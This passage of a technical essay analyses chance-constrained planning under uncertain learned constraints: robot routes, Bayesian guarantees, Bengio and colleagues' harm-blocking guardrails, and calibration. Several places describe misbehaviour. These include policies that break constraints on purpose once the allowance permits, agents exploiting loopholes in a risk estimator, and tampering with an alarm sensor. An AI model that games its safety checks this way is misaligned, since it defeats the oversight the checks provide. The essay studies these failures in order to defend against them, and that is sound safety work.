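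The mixture may still be unacceptable, because its violation probability is 0.05 only before the draw. A robot that has drawn route R sets off with a violation probability of 0.12. When the uncertainty is about the constraint, drawing again before each run also raises the probability of at least one violation. Over $n$ runs, that probability is $0.12\,[1 - (7/12)^n]$, which is 0.05 for one run, 0.08 for two and 0.11 for five, because the robot becomes more likely to have taken R at least once. If the robot draws once and keeps the same route, the probability stays at 0.05. A designer who wants the limit to cover the whole deployment should set it on $V_n$, or forbid randomisation and accept the longer route.

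### Violations on purpose

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, but it doesn't require the agent to try to avoid one. If a policy's violation probability is below the limit, it can use the remaining allowance to break the constraint intentionally when doing so improves its objective.

Suppose R is closed, L is open, and the cost counts only moves, with no reward for delivery and no penalty for damaging the robot. Falling into the stairwell after one move has a cost of 1, and a trip along L has a cost of 10. L uses 0.04 of the allowed violation probability of 0.05. The admissible policy with the lowest cost takes L on about 99% of runs and drives into the stairwell on the remaining 1%.

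The 2023 experiments by Schmid and colleagues show a related effect. In one, a simulated vehicle had to approach a target point while staying out of a restricted area with probability 0.9. Once the vehicle entered the area, its flag changed and no further penalty applied, so it continued through. An earlier method, based on Boole's inequality, penalizes every step in the area, so its vehicle left as fast as possible. Both methods were safe on 90% of runs, and the average cost was 7,260 with the flag and 7,580 without it.

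In another, a manager wanted to catch as many fish as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock above 13 units with probability 0.75. Below that level the stock almost never recovers. The flag policy caught 130.13 units, compared with 121.69 for the earlier method. Once the stock was in serious danger, the flag policy caught whatever was left. The earlier method was no better in this respect, since its policy was to crash the stock near the end, when few penalties could still accumulate.

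When there are several hypotheses, a violation under one of them removes only part of the delivery robot's restraint. After crossing d, it has no reason to obey H3, but its flags for the other hypotheses are still unset, and entering the stairwell would add 0.96 to its probability of a violation. It loses all restraint only once it has certainly violated the constraints under every hypothesis.

How much this matters depends on whether the harm can be undone. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) contrast an office that is at 26 °C instead of 23 °C with an aircraft. An occasional warm afternoon may be worth the energy it saves, but fuel saved because a plane crashed should not count in favor of its flight plan.

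They measured the effect on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target within 15 steps, without touching an obstacle, in at least 60% of runs. The cost was the total speed command. They compared the standard formulation, which minimises the average cost of all runs, with one that minimises the cost of successful runs only. They computed both policies by dynamic programming, and the table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

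| Environment | Standard: unsafe runs | Standard: safe runs | Standard: all runs | Safe-optimal: unsafe runs | Safe-optimal: safe runs | Safe-optimal: all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 9.84 | 6.85 | 16.23 | 12.53 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 9.46 | 6.75 | 14.31 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 8.47 | 6.83 | 12.63 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 5.85 | 4.10 | 7.04 | 5.93 |

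Unsafe runs cost less than 1 under the standard formulation because the vehicle mostly stayed near the start and never attempted the trip. On the remaining runs it took a cautious, high-cost route. The safe-optimal policy attempted the trip every time and failed when a risky shortcut went wrong. Its successful runs cost between 1% and 24% less. Its average cost over all runs was higher in every environment, so the standard policy does perform better on the measure it optimises.

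Loosening the safety requirement also did not improve the standard policy's performance on successful runs. In the environment with a slit, allowing more failures only made the vehicle stay put on more runs.

### Counting only the successful runs

The obvious way to optimise only the successful runs is to set the cost of every unsafe run to zero, but that creates a new incentive. When a run is turning out to be expensive, the policy can make its cost disappear by breaking the constraint. The 2026 paper avoids this by giving each run $\tau$ a weight $a(\tau)$ between 0 and 1, which the planner chooses together with the policy:

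$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[a(\tau)\,\text{cost}(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[a(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ is safe}]\big] \ge \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the required probability of safety. At the optimum, unsafe runs have weight 0, and so do safe runs whose cost exceeds a threshold. An expensive run therefore counts for nothing whether it ends safely or not, and the policy gains nothing by making it unsafe.

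In a one-step example from the paper, doing nothing has cost 0 and is always unsafe, while trying has cost 1 and succeeds half the time. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the standard optimum is to try on half of the runs, which gives 25% safety. Under the new formulation, trying every time and giving the successful runs a weight of one half is also optimal, and it gives 50% safety. Because policies can tie, Schmid and colleagues add a second optimisation that selects the safest one. They found no measurable ambiguity of this kind in their larger experiments.

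The weight depends on the whole run, but the planner only needs to know whether the run was safe and what its total cost was. Schmid and colleagues add the running cost to the state, and they add a final artificial step at which the planner decides whether to count the run. The result is again a constrained Markov decision process. In the experiments, the extra variable turned a grid of 2,500 positions into 562,500 states, and solving the problem for one value of $\lambda$ took 80 to 110 seconds.

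They assume the constraint is known. With a posterior, a single run can be safe under some hypotheses and unsafe under others. A natural extension would weight the run's cost by the posterior probability of the hypotheses whose flags show no violation so far. The planner would then need to track both the flags and the running cost.

### Learning the policy

Dynamic programming needs the transition probabilities and a state space small enough to enumerate. For continuous states, Cordiano and colleagues train a neural network before deployment to approximate the value function for a range of starting states and values of $\lambda$, which leaves little computation while the system runs. In the 2026 experiments, Schmid and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the same four environments. Training took between 91 and 132 minutes, and the successful runs had a lower cost than those from dynamic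 programming only in the simple environment. In the environment with a slit, the learned policy never found the shortcut. The reward arrives only at the end of a successful run, which makes learning slow or unstable.

Lu and Yi studied how much data a learner needs when the transition probabilities are unknown. In their problem, each step uses up part of a safety budget, and the total may exceed the budget with probability at most $\delta$. The state includes the remaining budget, rounded down, so that the probability $q$ of overspending from state $s$ with budget $b$ at step $h$ follows a recursion:

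$$q(s, b, h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, q(s', b', h+1).$$

Here $a$ is the policy's action and $b'$ is the budget left after taking it. The learner samples the result of each action in each state many times and builds a set of transition probabilities compatible with the samples. At every step of the recursion it uses the least favourable probabilities in that set, which gives an upper bound on the violation probability.

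If the sets contain the true probabilities, the bound holds for all policies at once, including one that the learner chose after looking at the data. This avoids the problem with choosing and checking a plan on the same samples. The number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$M\left(\frac{G^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{G}{\rho^2}\right), \qquad G = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

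where $M$ is the number of states times the number of actions, $G$ is roughly the number of steps that matter when later rewards are discounted by $\gamma$, and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward. The learner competes with the best policy that meets the limit with a margin of $\rho$. Lu and Yi also prove that no learner can do substantially better in general.

The formula counts only the original states, not the budget levels, because the budget changes in a known way. Flags also change in a known way, so the same reasoning should apply to an uncertain constraint. The amount of data needed would then not grow with the $2^K$ patterns, although the computation would. The theorem covers only deterministic policies, and it assumes that each action has a bounded number of possible outcomes and that some solver can find a nearly optimal certified policy. Lu and Yi don't claim that such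 a solver runs efficiently.

For randomised policies, they give a method that learns a policy directly from simulated runs and then tests it on fresh ones. If the policy fails the test, the method returns no policy. The test is simple but needs many runs. With one constraint, 95% confidence and a limit of 0.05, it needs about 74,000 runs to guarantee that it accepts a policy whose violation probability is 0.04, the same as route L's. The binomial test on posterior samples accepted L 96% of the time with 5,000 samples.

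Lu and Yi tested the first method on a battery in a standard model of a small power grid, limiting the probability of excessive line overload to 0.15. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the method found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. A baseline that limits the expected cost produced no policy with up to 10,000 samples, and even with perfect knowledge of the grid it reached only 4.455. The returns differ by only about 0.2%, so in this problem the chance constraint's main advantage was needing much less data.

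## What a posterior bound says about the true constraint

All the calculations so far take the constraint posterior as given. Under that posterior, a violation probability of 0.04 is the proportion of floors on which L breaks the constraint, among many floors that look the same to the robot. It doesn't forecast how often the robot will break the constraint on the actual floor, because there either every trip along L breaks it or none does.

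Suppose a company puts the same robot in thousands of buildings, and in each one the robot learns from a record of that building's staff. Some of these records lead to the posterior in the robot's table. If the robot's assumptions are right, about 4% of the buildings with such a record have a closed-off area on L, and the robot can't tell which ones. "At most 5%" then means that the robot breaks the constraint in at most 5% of the buildings where it sets off on a route that passed its test.

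### The Bayesian guarantee

This claim follows from two premises. First, the constraint in each building is drawn from the prior $p(\theta)$, so each hypothesis is true as often as the prior implies. Second, people produce their demonstrations $D$ with the probabilities in the likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$. The planner may use any procedure that turns $D$ into a plan $\pi_D$, and it certifies the plan if $V(\pi_D) \le \delta$.

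Take all the buildings with one particular record $D$. The planner produces the same plan in each of them. By Bayes's rule, $\theta$ is the true constraint in a share $p(\theta \mid D)$ of these buildings, so the plan breaks the true constraint with probability

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\, p(\pi_D, \theta) = V(\pi_D) \le \delta.$$

This holds for every record that leads to a certified plan, so it also holds on average over those records:

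$$\Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{certified}) = \sum_D \Pr(D \mid \text{certified})\, V(\pi_D) \le \delta.$$

The proof holds however the planner finds the plan. The planner may search many routes for one that barely passes, or keep collecting demonstrations until a route passes. Reusing posterior samples to choose and check a plan was a problem only because the samples approximate the posterior imperfectly, whereas here the planner has the exact value of $V$.

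The earlier example, in which a passage scores 10 and a detour scores 9, can serve as a check. The passage is forbidden with prior probability 0.1, and a person who enters it when it is forbidden loses 3 points, so people use it with probability 0.12 if it is forbidden and 0.73 if it is allowed. The robot sees one trip in each of 10,000 buildings. If the person takes the detour, the probability that the passage is forbidden rises to 0.27 and the robot stays out. If the person goes through, the probability falls to 0.018 and the robot uses the passage. The robot uses it in 119 of the 1,000 buildings where it is forbidden and in 6,580 of the other 9,000. It therefore breaks the constraint in 119 of the 6,699 buildings where it uses the passage, or 1.8%, matching the probability it calculated.

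But the robot enters the passage in 12% of the buildings where it is forbidden, more than twice the risk level. This is consistent with the guarantee, which, like the averaged bound, protects each constraint only in proportion to its probability. Here it ensures only that the violation rate in buildings with a forbidden passage is at most $0.05/0.1$, or 50%.

### A prior that is wrong

If the prior is only somewhat wrong, the guarantee weakens in proportion. If no constraint is more than $c$ times as common in real buildings as the prior implies, each hypothesis contributes at most $c$ times as many violations as it would if the prior were correct. The share of all buildings in which the robot certifies a plan and breaks the constraint is therefore at most $c\,\delta$.

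In the passage example, suppose the passage is forbidden in 40% of buildings rather than the 10% the robot assumes, so $c = 4$. After seeing one person go through, the robot still calculates a risk of 1.8%, but of the 4,864 passages it enters, 477 (9.8%) are forbidden. More demonstrations would correct this underestimate at a tempting passage, but would help little at an unattractive one or in the store room.

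If the prior gives the true constraint probability zero, as with the box that was missing from the robot arm's model of the storage rack, $c$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. More data can't fix this, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior stays zero. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the posterior never settles. A coin is fair, but the learner considers only two possibilities, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands tails 75% of the time, and starts with equal odds on each. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. Whenever heads lead by three, the learner is 96% sure of the first coin, and whenever tails lead by three, it is 96% sure of the second. If the tosses continue forever, both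 will almost surely happen infinitely often.

When the truth is missing from the list of hypotheses and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that best predict people's routes. These can still be wrong about a cell that nobody had a reason to cross.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Under the hard constraint model, a single mistaken trip through a passage rules out the constraint forbidding it. Suppose people actually take a wrong turn into a forbidden passage on 2% of trips. The robot watches some number of trips in each of 10,000 buildings, and the passage is forbidden in 1,000 of them. It enters the passage if it has seen anyone go through.

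| Trips the robot watches | Forbidden passages it enters | Allowed passages it enters | Share of entries that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6,580 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 96 | 8,987 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 332 | 9,000 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 867 | 9,000 | 8.8% |

The robot calculates a violation probability of exactly 0 for each of these entries. The true violation rate rises with more data, because a longer record is more likely to contain a mistake. With 100 trips, the true rate is well above the risk level of 0.05.

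The remedy is a likelihood that allows for people's mistakes. If 19 of 20 people go round the passage and one goes through, a model with the correct 2% mistake rate gives odds of more than 100 million to one that the passage is forbidden. The finite penalty from the earlier section, which implies a 12% mistake rate, leads to the same conclusion. Assuming that people rarely make mistakes, rather than never, can therefore move the posterior from one extreme to the other.

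Habits are another source of error. If people avoid an allowed passage out of habit, then after five trips the robot assigns probability 0.99 to the passage being forbidden. This slows the robot down and can also make it less careful elsewhere, because the probabilities of competing hypotheses add up to 1, so raising one lowers others.

For example, if I change the robot's table so that H2 has probability 0.06 and H1 has 0.82, route L fails the limit of 0.05. The robot then sees two people go around cell d, although the way through d scores one point more. They prefer the detour because it passes the coffee machine, but in the model a detour can result only from a constraint or from chance. With $\kappa = 1$, each detour is 3.7 times as likely under H3 as under the other hypotheses. H3 rises from 0.04 to 0.37, and the other probabilities shrink by about a third. H2 falls to 0.04, and the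 robot accepts L, although nobody's behaviour near L has changed. Under a prior that treated the two areas as independent, the detours around d would not have affected the probability that L violates the constraint.

A demonstrator's habit acts like a reward term that the learner has left out. Because the learner usually assumes that it knows the reward, it updates its posterior as if every unmodelled preference were evidence about safety.

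### An approximate posterior

The computed posterior can be inaccurate even if the prior and the demonstrator model are both right. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which addresses the related problem of inferring rewards from a noisily rational expert, notes that the posterior can be calculated exactly only in a few special cases.

The approximation weakens the guarantee by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest error in the probability of any set of hypotheses. If this distance is $\Delta$, a plan with an approximate violation probability of at most $\delta$ has a true one of at most $\delta + \Delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 0.03$, the limit is 0.08. The error might be much smaller than $\Delta$ for an ordinary plan, but an optimising planner looks for plans that seem safe, and some seem safe only because the approximation is wrong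 about them. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar concern that an AI agent might learn to propose actions that exploit loopholes in the risk estimator, and they list correcting for the estimator's errors as an open problem.

*Simulation-based calibration* can measure this kind of error. A tester repeatedly draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data with it, computes the approximate posterior from those data, and checks whether, say, the 90% interval contains the parameter. *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (2026), a study of tests on metal samples, explains that if the posterior is exact, the true value is statistically indistinguishable from a random draw from it, so 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. The Bayesian guarantee rests on the same fact.

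Neural approximations of the posterior are mostly well calibrated, with exceptions. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reports intervals with about the right coverage on most tasks, but they were clearly overconfident on one where the model also had to learn 92 dimensions of irrelevant noise. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) shows mild overconfidence in 200 trials on an oscillator. An overconfident posterior gives too little probability to unlikely hypotheses, and a chance constraint depends most on those. In *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025), calibration improved with more training simulations.

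None of these studies is about safety constraints, but the method applies to them too. A tester can draw constraints from the prior, simulate demonstrators, run the whole planner and count how many certified plans violate the constraint that was drawn. With 10,000 certified plans and a violation rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. Chou and colleagues did a test of this kind with 500,000 simulated quadrotor runs.

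The test cannot detect a wrong prior or a wrong demonstrator model, because the simulated demonstrators follow the same model that the learner assumes. The robot in the table of mistaken trips would pass perfectly, since none of its simulated people would ever enter a forbidden passage. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* states that an exact posterior has correct coverage under the true model, so any deviation indicates a problem with the approximation. Checking the prior and the demonstrator model requires other evidence, such as data from real buildings.

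### Tests on learned constraints and rewards

Tests of this kind seem to be rare for constraint posteriors. Experiments on constraint learning usually measure how close the learned constraint is to the true one. A typical example, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), reports the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions and the share of steps on which the resulting policy breaks the true constraint. That share fell to nearly zero in both test environments. Neither measure compares a claimed probability with an observed frequency. The demonstrators were simulated, noisily rational agents with full knowledge of the constraint, so the experiment doesn't show what effect habits or mistakes would have.

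Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues come closer, because their method is supposed to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with the confidence that the designer chose. This would be a strong guarantee, since any plan that satisfies a stricter constraint also satisfies the true one. But they train their network to make the expert's trajectories likely under one percentile of its Beta distribution, and the rest of the distribution doesn't enter the objective. The network's structure keeps the distribution wide when data are scarce, because each expert trajectory adds at most one count of evidence for or against. That is a sensible design, but the objective doesn't ensure that constraints returned with 90% confidence are strict enough 90% of the time, so only a test can show whether they are.

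The closest test, in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022), concerns rewards. The aim is for a robot to judge when it has seen enough demonstrations. The robot samples reward functions from its posterior and calculates how much worse its policy is than the best one under each sample, as a fraction of the gap between the best policy and a random one. It takes a high percentile of these losses as an upper bound on its true loss, going slightly higher to allow for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 independent samples and a 95% bound, it would use about the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th.

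Trinh and colleagues tested bounds at 90%, 95% and 99% on random 5-by-5 grids with four kinds of cell. The bounds were high after one or two demonstrations and close to zero after five or six. They were above the true loss in almost all grids, which is encouraging about safety but weaker evidence of calibration, because a 90% bound that almost always holds is too cautious. The extra margin for sampling error is probably part of the reason for the caution. The test also favoured the method, because the simulated demonstrators chose optimal actions and the true reward had the form that the robot assumed.

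### A bound for the hypothesis that is true

The Bayesian guarantee averages over buildings, but a manager whose building has a forbidden passage may want a guarantee for that building. Bengio and colleagues look for this kind of guarantee for AI systems. They propose a check that runs before each action and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. Harm can be any yes-or-no event, including the violation of a safety constraint.

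Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging the members' predictions amounts to a vote, and the member who is right may be in the minority. If the committee instead adopts the highest prediction of harm, it cannot underestimate the true risk. In practice some theories are much less plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues weight each one by its posterior probability.

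For a plan $\pi$, their rule selects the hypothesis

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\max_\theta\; p(\theta \mid D)\, p(\pi,\theta),$$

and uses $p(\pi, \tilde\theta)$ as the bound. The second factor favours hypotheses under which the plan is dangerous, and the first keeps the rule from choosing an absurd one. For the delivery robot, the rule gives these results at a limit of 0.05.

| Route | Product for H1 | Product for H2 | Product for each of H3, H4 and H5 | Selected | Bound | Verdict |
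|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | H2 | 1 | reject |
| S | 0.0336 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | H1 | 0.04 | accept |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | H3, H4 or H5 | 1 | reject |

Unlike the averaged bound, the new rule distinguishes L from S. It rejects L because L is certain to fail under the only hypothesis that makes it dangerous. S has a 0.04 probability of failing under every hypothesis.

The proof that the bound covers the true hypothesis $\theta^*$ needs just two inequalities. Suppose $\theta^*$ has the highest posterior probability. Then

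$$p(\theta^* \mid D)\,p(\pi,\tilde\theta) \;\ge\; p(\tilde\theta \mid D)\,p(\pi,\tilde\theta) \;\ge\; p(\theta^* \mid D)\,p(\pi,\theta^*).$$

The first step holds because $\theta^*$ is the most probable hypothesis, and the second because $\tilde\theta$ maximises the product. Dividing by $p(\theta^* \mid D)$ gives $p(\pi,\tilde\theta) \ge p(\pi,\theta^*)$.

The remaining step is to show that the truth eventually becomes the most probable hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues prove this for independent observations from a fixed distribution (*i.i.d.* data), using a theorem by Joseph Doob. If the truth is drawn from the prior, the posterior converges to it with probability 1. When the list of hypotheses is finite or countable, the same must be true for each hypothesis with positive prior probability. If the posterior had a positive probability of failing to converge when one such $\theta$ was true,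 the overall probability of failure would also be positive, which contradicts the theorem. The hypotheses must also predict different data, since no amount of evidence can separate two that don't.

### When there is enough data

The theorem proves that some number of observations is sufficient but doesn't give that number, and the robot can't tell from its data whether it has reached it. The number depends on how differently the two hypotheses predict the data, because that difference determines how much each observation raises the log odds of the true hypothesis on average. Suppose the passage is forbidden, with prior probability 0.1, and nobody ever enters it. The true hypothesis becomes the more probable one after 2 trips if the passage would have scored 10, but only after 328 trips if it would have scored 4.

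Before that point, the rule can fail badly. Suppose H2 has probability 0.02, H1 has probability 0.86, and the wet patch is back at the start of L, where the robot slips with probability 0.03. The product is $0.02 \times 1 = 0.02$ for H2 and $0.86 \times 0.03 \approx 0.026$ for H1, so the rule selects H1, sets the bound at 0.03 and accepts the route. If H2 is true, the robot is certain to break the constraint.

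Without the wet patch, the rule rejects L, because H2 is then the only hypothesis with a product above zero. This would happen even if H2 had a probability of one in a million. Adding a danger to the route thus makes the rule accept it. This is consistent with the theorem, since both verdicts come before H2 could be the most probable hypothesis, but it makes the rule hard to recommend for small amounts of data.

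Independence is also a strong assumption. Staff copy each other's routes, and a robot that chooses its next action based on earlier results does not produce independent data.

### Dependent data

When each observation may depend on earlier ones in any way, Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker but more useful result. If $\theta^*$ is the true constraint, then with probability at least $1 - \eta$ its posterior probability never falls below $\eta\, p(\theta^*)$. The $1 - \eta$ probability is over the data that may be generated, with the true constraint held fixed.

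The proof follows the quantity $W = 1/p(\theta^* \mid D)$. When a new observation $z$ arrives, Bayes's rule multiplies $W$ by $M(z)/P^*(z)$, where $M(z)$ is the probability that the learner gave to $z$ and $P^*(z)$ is its probability under the truth. The average multiplier is

$$\sum_{z} P^*(z)\,\frac{M(z)}{P^*(z)} \;\le\; \sum_z M(z) = 1,$$

with the first sum over observations that are possible under the truth. On average, then, $W$ never rises. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If its price could rise by a factor of $1/\eta$ with a probability above $\eta$, a buyer who sold at that point would make money on average. So the probability of such a rise is at most $\eta$.

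This leads to a second rule. The robot ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Its bound is the highest violation probability among the hypotheses it keeps. If $\alpha < \eta\, p(\theta^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \eta$ the robot keeps the true hypothesis at all times, and as long as it does, the bound is at least as high as the true risk. Unlike the rule for independent data, this one needs no minimum amount of data.

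If the probabilities in the robot's table were also its prior, the smallest prior probability would be 0.04, and $\eta = 0.05$ would require $\alpha$ to be below 0.002. All five hypotheses would then stay on the list, L and R would get a bound of 1, and the robot would take S. L would become admissible only if the posterior probability of H2 fell to around 0.002. An ordinary chance constraint lets the robot ignore H2 at 0.05, so protecting the true hypothesis requires about 25 times as much evidence here.

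A larger $\alpha$ brings back the old problem. At $\alpha = 0.05$, only H1 remains and the robot accepts both L and R. At $\alpha = 0.044$, one of the four unlikely hypotheses also remains. The four are tied, so an arbitrary choice among them determines which route the robot rejects.

The designer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so $\alpha$ has to be small enough for the least probable one. That is feasible with five hypotheses. With a uniform prior over the $2^{100}$ possible sets of forbidden cells on a 100-cell floor, $\alpha$ would have to be about $4 \times 10^{-32}$, and almost any hypothesis that the data don't contradict outright could rule out a plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem of overcaution, since some simple hypotheses that classify harmless actions as harmful may remain consistent with the data however much of it there is. They suggest that a mentor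 who demonstrates safe behaviour could help.

The paper also gives a cruder bound that requires no list. This bound is the largest product of posterior and violation probability, divided by $\eta\,p(\theta^*)$. For L, it is $0.04/0.002 = 20$, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

A related difficulty arises when the robot learns about violations from a sensor. Under one hypothesis, a violation may be entering a forbidden area, and under another, it may be the alarm recording an entry. As long as the alarm works, both hypotheses predict the same data, so the data can't distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, both stay on the list of constraints the robot must satisfy. If tampering with the alarm is also a violation under the first hypothesis, the robot will avoid tampering even though it has never seen an example of it.

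### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a simulated bandit game. In each episode the agent chooses repeatedly among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. An unknown list of ten zeros and ones determines which features earn reward, and every payoff includes random noise. All 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at the start, and the agent updates its beliefs after each payoff. If a payoff exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average payoff of the best action in a typical episode, so the most rewarding actions tend to be the most dangerous.

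Bengio and colleagues tested four guardrails that block any action whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a cutoff. One estimates this probability with the posterior average, as a limit on $V$ for a single action would. Two use the rules above, and the fourth uses the true list, which a guardrail would not normally have. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for several cutoffs.

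The rule designed for independent data was very cautious, although its assumptions don't hold in this game. The rule for dependent data blocked almost every action when $\alpha$ was near 0, which led to few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The posterior average caused no explosions at low cutoffs and many at high ones.

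So the cautious rules showed no clear advantage over the average. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the true list came from the agent's own prior and the agent knew exactly how payoffs arise. These are the two premises of the Bayesian guarantee, so the posterior average was the correct probability of an explosion. A wrong prior or a wrong payoff model would more fairly test rules meant to protect against an unlucky truth, though both rules still require the truth to have positive prior probability.

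Even the guardrail that was given the true constraint had many explosions at a cutoff of 0.1. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion with probability 0.93, so limiting the risk of each step again fails to limit the risk of the whole run.

A second experiment measured how often the rule for dependent data overestimates the true risk. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least $1 - 1024\,\alpha$, which is 90% at $\alpha = 0.0001$ but gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. For larger $\alpha$, the actual frequency was far above this bound. But when $\alpha$ was large, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 0.5, so the high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions. Because it counts all actions equally, the overall frequency is a poor measure of how the rule performs on the actions a guardrail is meant to stop.

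### Guarantees over a distribution of problems

*Conformal prediction* uses no prior and relies instead on past cases where the truth is known. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, from July 2026, applies it to a robot with a known constraint and an imperfect model of its own motion. For each of 100 randomly drawn planning problems, the robot's designers carry out plans on the real robot and record the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths. For a 90% guarantee, they take the 91st smallest of the 100 distances.

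A new problem from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so its distance is at most the 91st smallest with probability $91/101$, just over 0.9. The planner enlarges every obstacle by this 91st distance and shrinks the goal region by the same amount. If the real path stays within that distance of the plan, the robot avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal.

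In a simulated quadrotor test with random wind, the robot completed about 80% of the returned plans at a required safety level of 30%, and all of them at 90%. Without the enlarged obstacles, it completed about 55%. The method was safer than required, but the planner found plans for fewer problems as the required level rose.

The conformal guarantee's probability covers all the problems drawn, including those for which the planner finds no plan. If it found plans for only half of them, a 10% failure rate overall could mean that 20% of the returned plans fail. The Bayesian guarantee avoids this problem because it holds separately for every record that leads to a certified plan. But the conformal guarantee doesn't need a correct prior, only new problems that come from the same source as the old ones.

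*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies the idea to a constraint learned from labelled camera images. Its classifier is calibrated on images of violations, and if future violations resemble these, it detects each with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This guarantee does not extend to plans. If the classifier misses 5% of violations, it labels some forbidden states safe, and a planner that optimises reward may favour paths through them. The states on those paths would then no longer resemble the calibration images.

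If a robot infers its constraint from demonstrations, a designer could calibrate it on buildings whose managers have since disclosed the true rules. In each one, the robot computes its posterior and adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses at least as probable as the true one. With 100 buildings and a 95% guarantee, the designer takes the 96th smallest total as the threshold. In a new building, the robot calculates the same total for every hypothesis, keeps those at or below the threshold, and must satisfy all of them. The true constraint is among them in at least 95% of buildings, even if the prior, the demonstrator model and the approximation are all wrong. If the robot's posteriors were overconfident in the 100 buildings, the threshold is higher and the robot has to keep more hypotheses. If the true constraint was missing from the robot's list of hypotheses in five or more of those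 buildings, no finite threshold exists, and the designer learns that the list is inadequate.

*Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (2023) does something similar for approximate posteriors. It sets aside 10% of the simulated data for calibration, which took less than a second per task and corrected the coverage. Because the calibration data come from the simulator, this corrects approximation errors but not a wrong model of the demonstrator. To correct for that, the designer needs real buildings with known rules.

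The correction also doesn't protect individual floors. If the threshold came out at 0.9, the delivery robot would keep only H1, whose total is 0.84, because the other four are tied and each has a total of 1. The robot could then take route R, which has a violation probability of 0.12 under the robot's own posterior. The 95% guarantee would still hold over all the buildings, but the failures would be concentrated on floors like this one.
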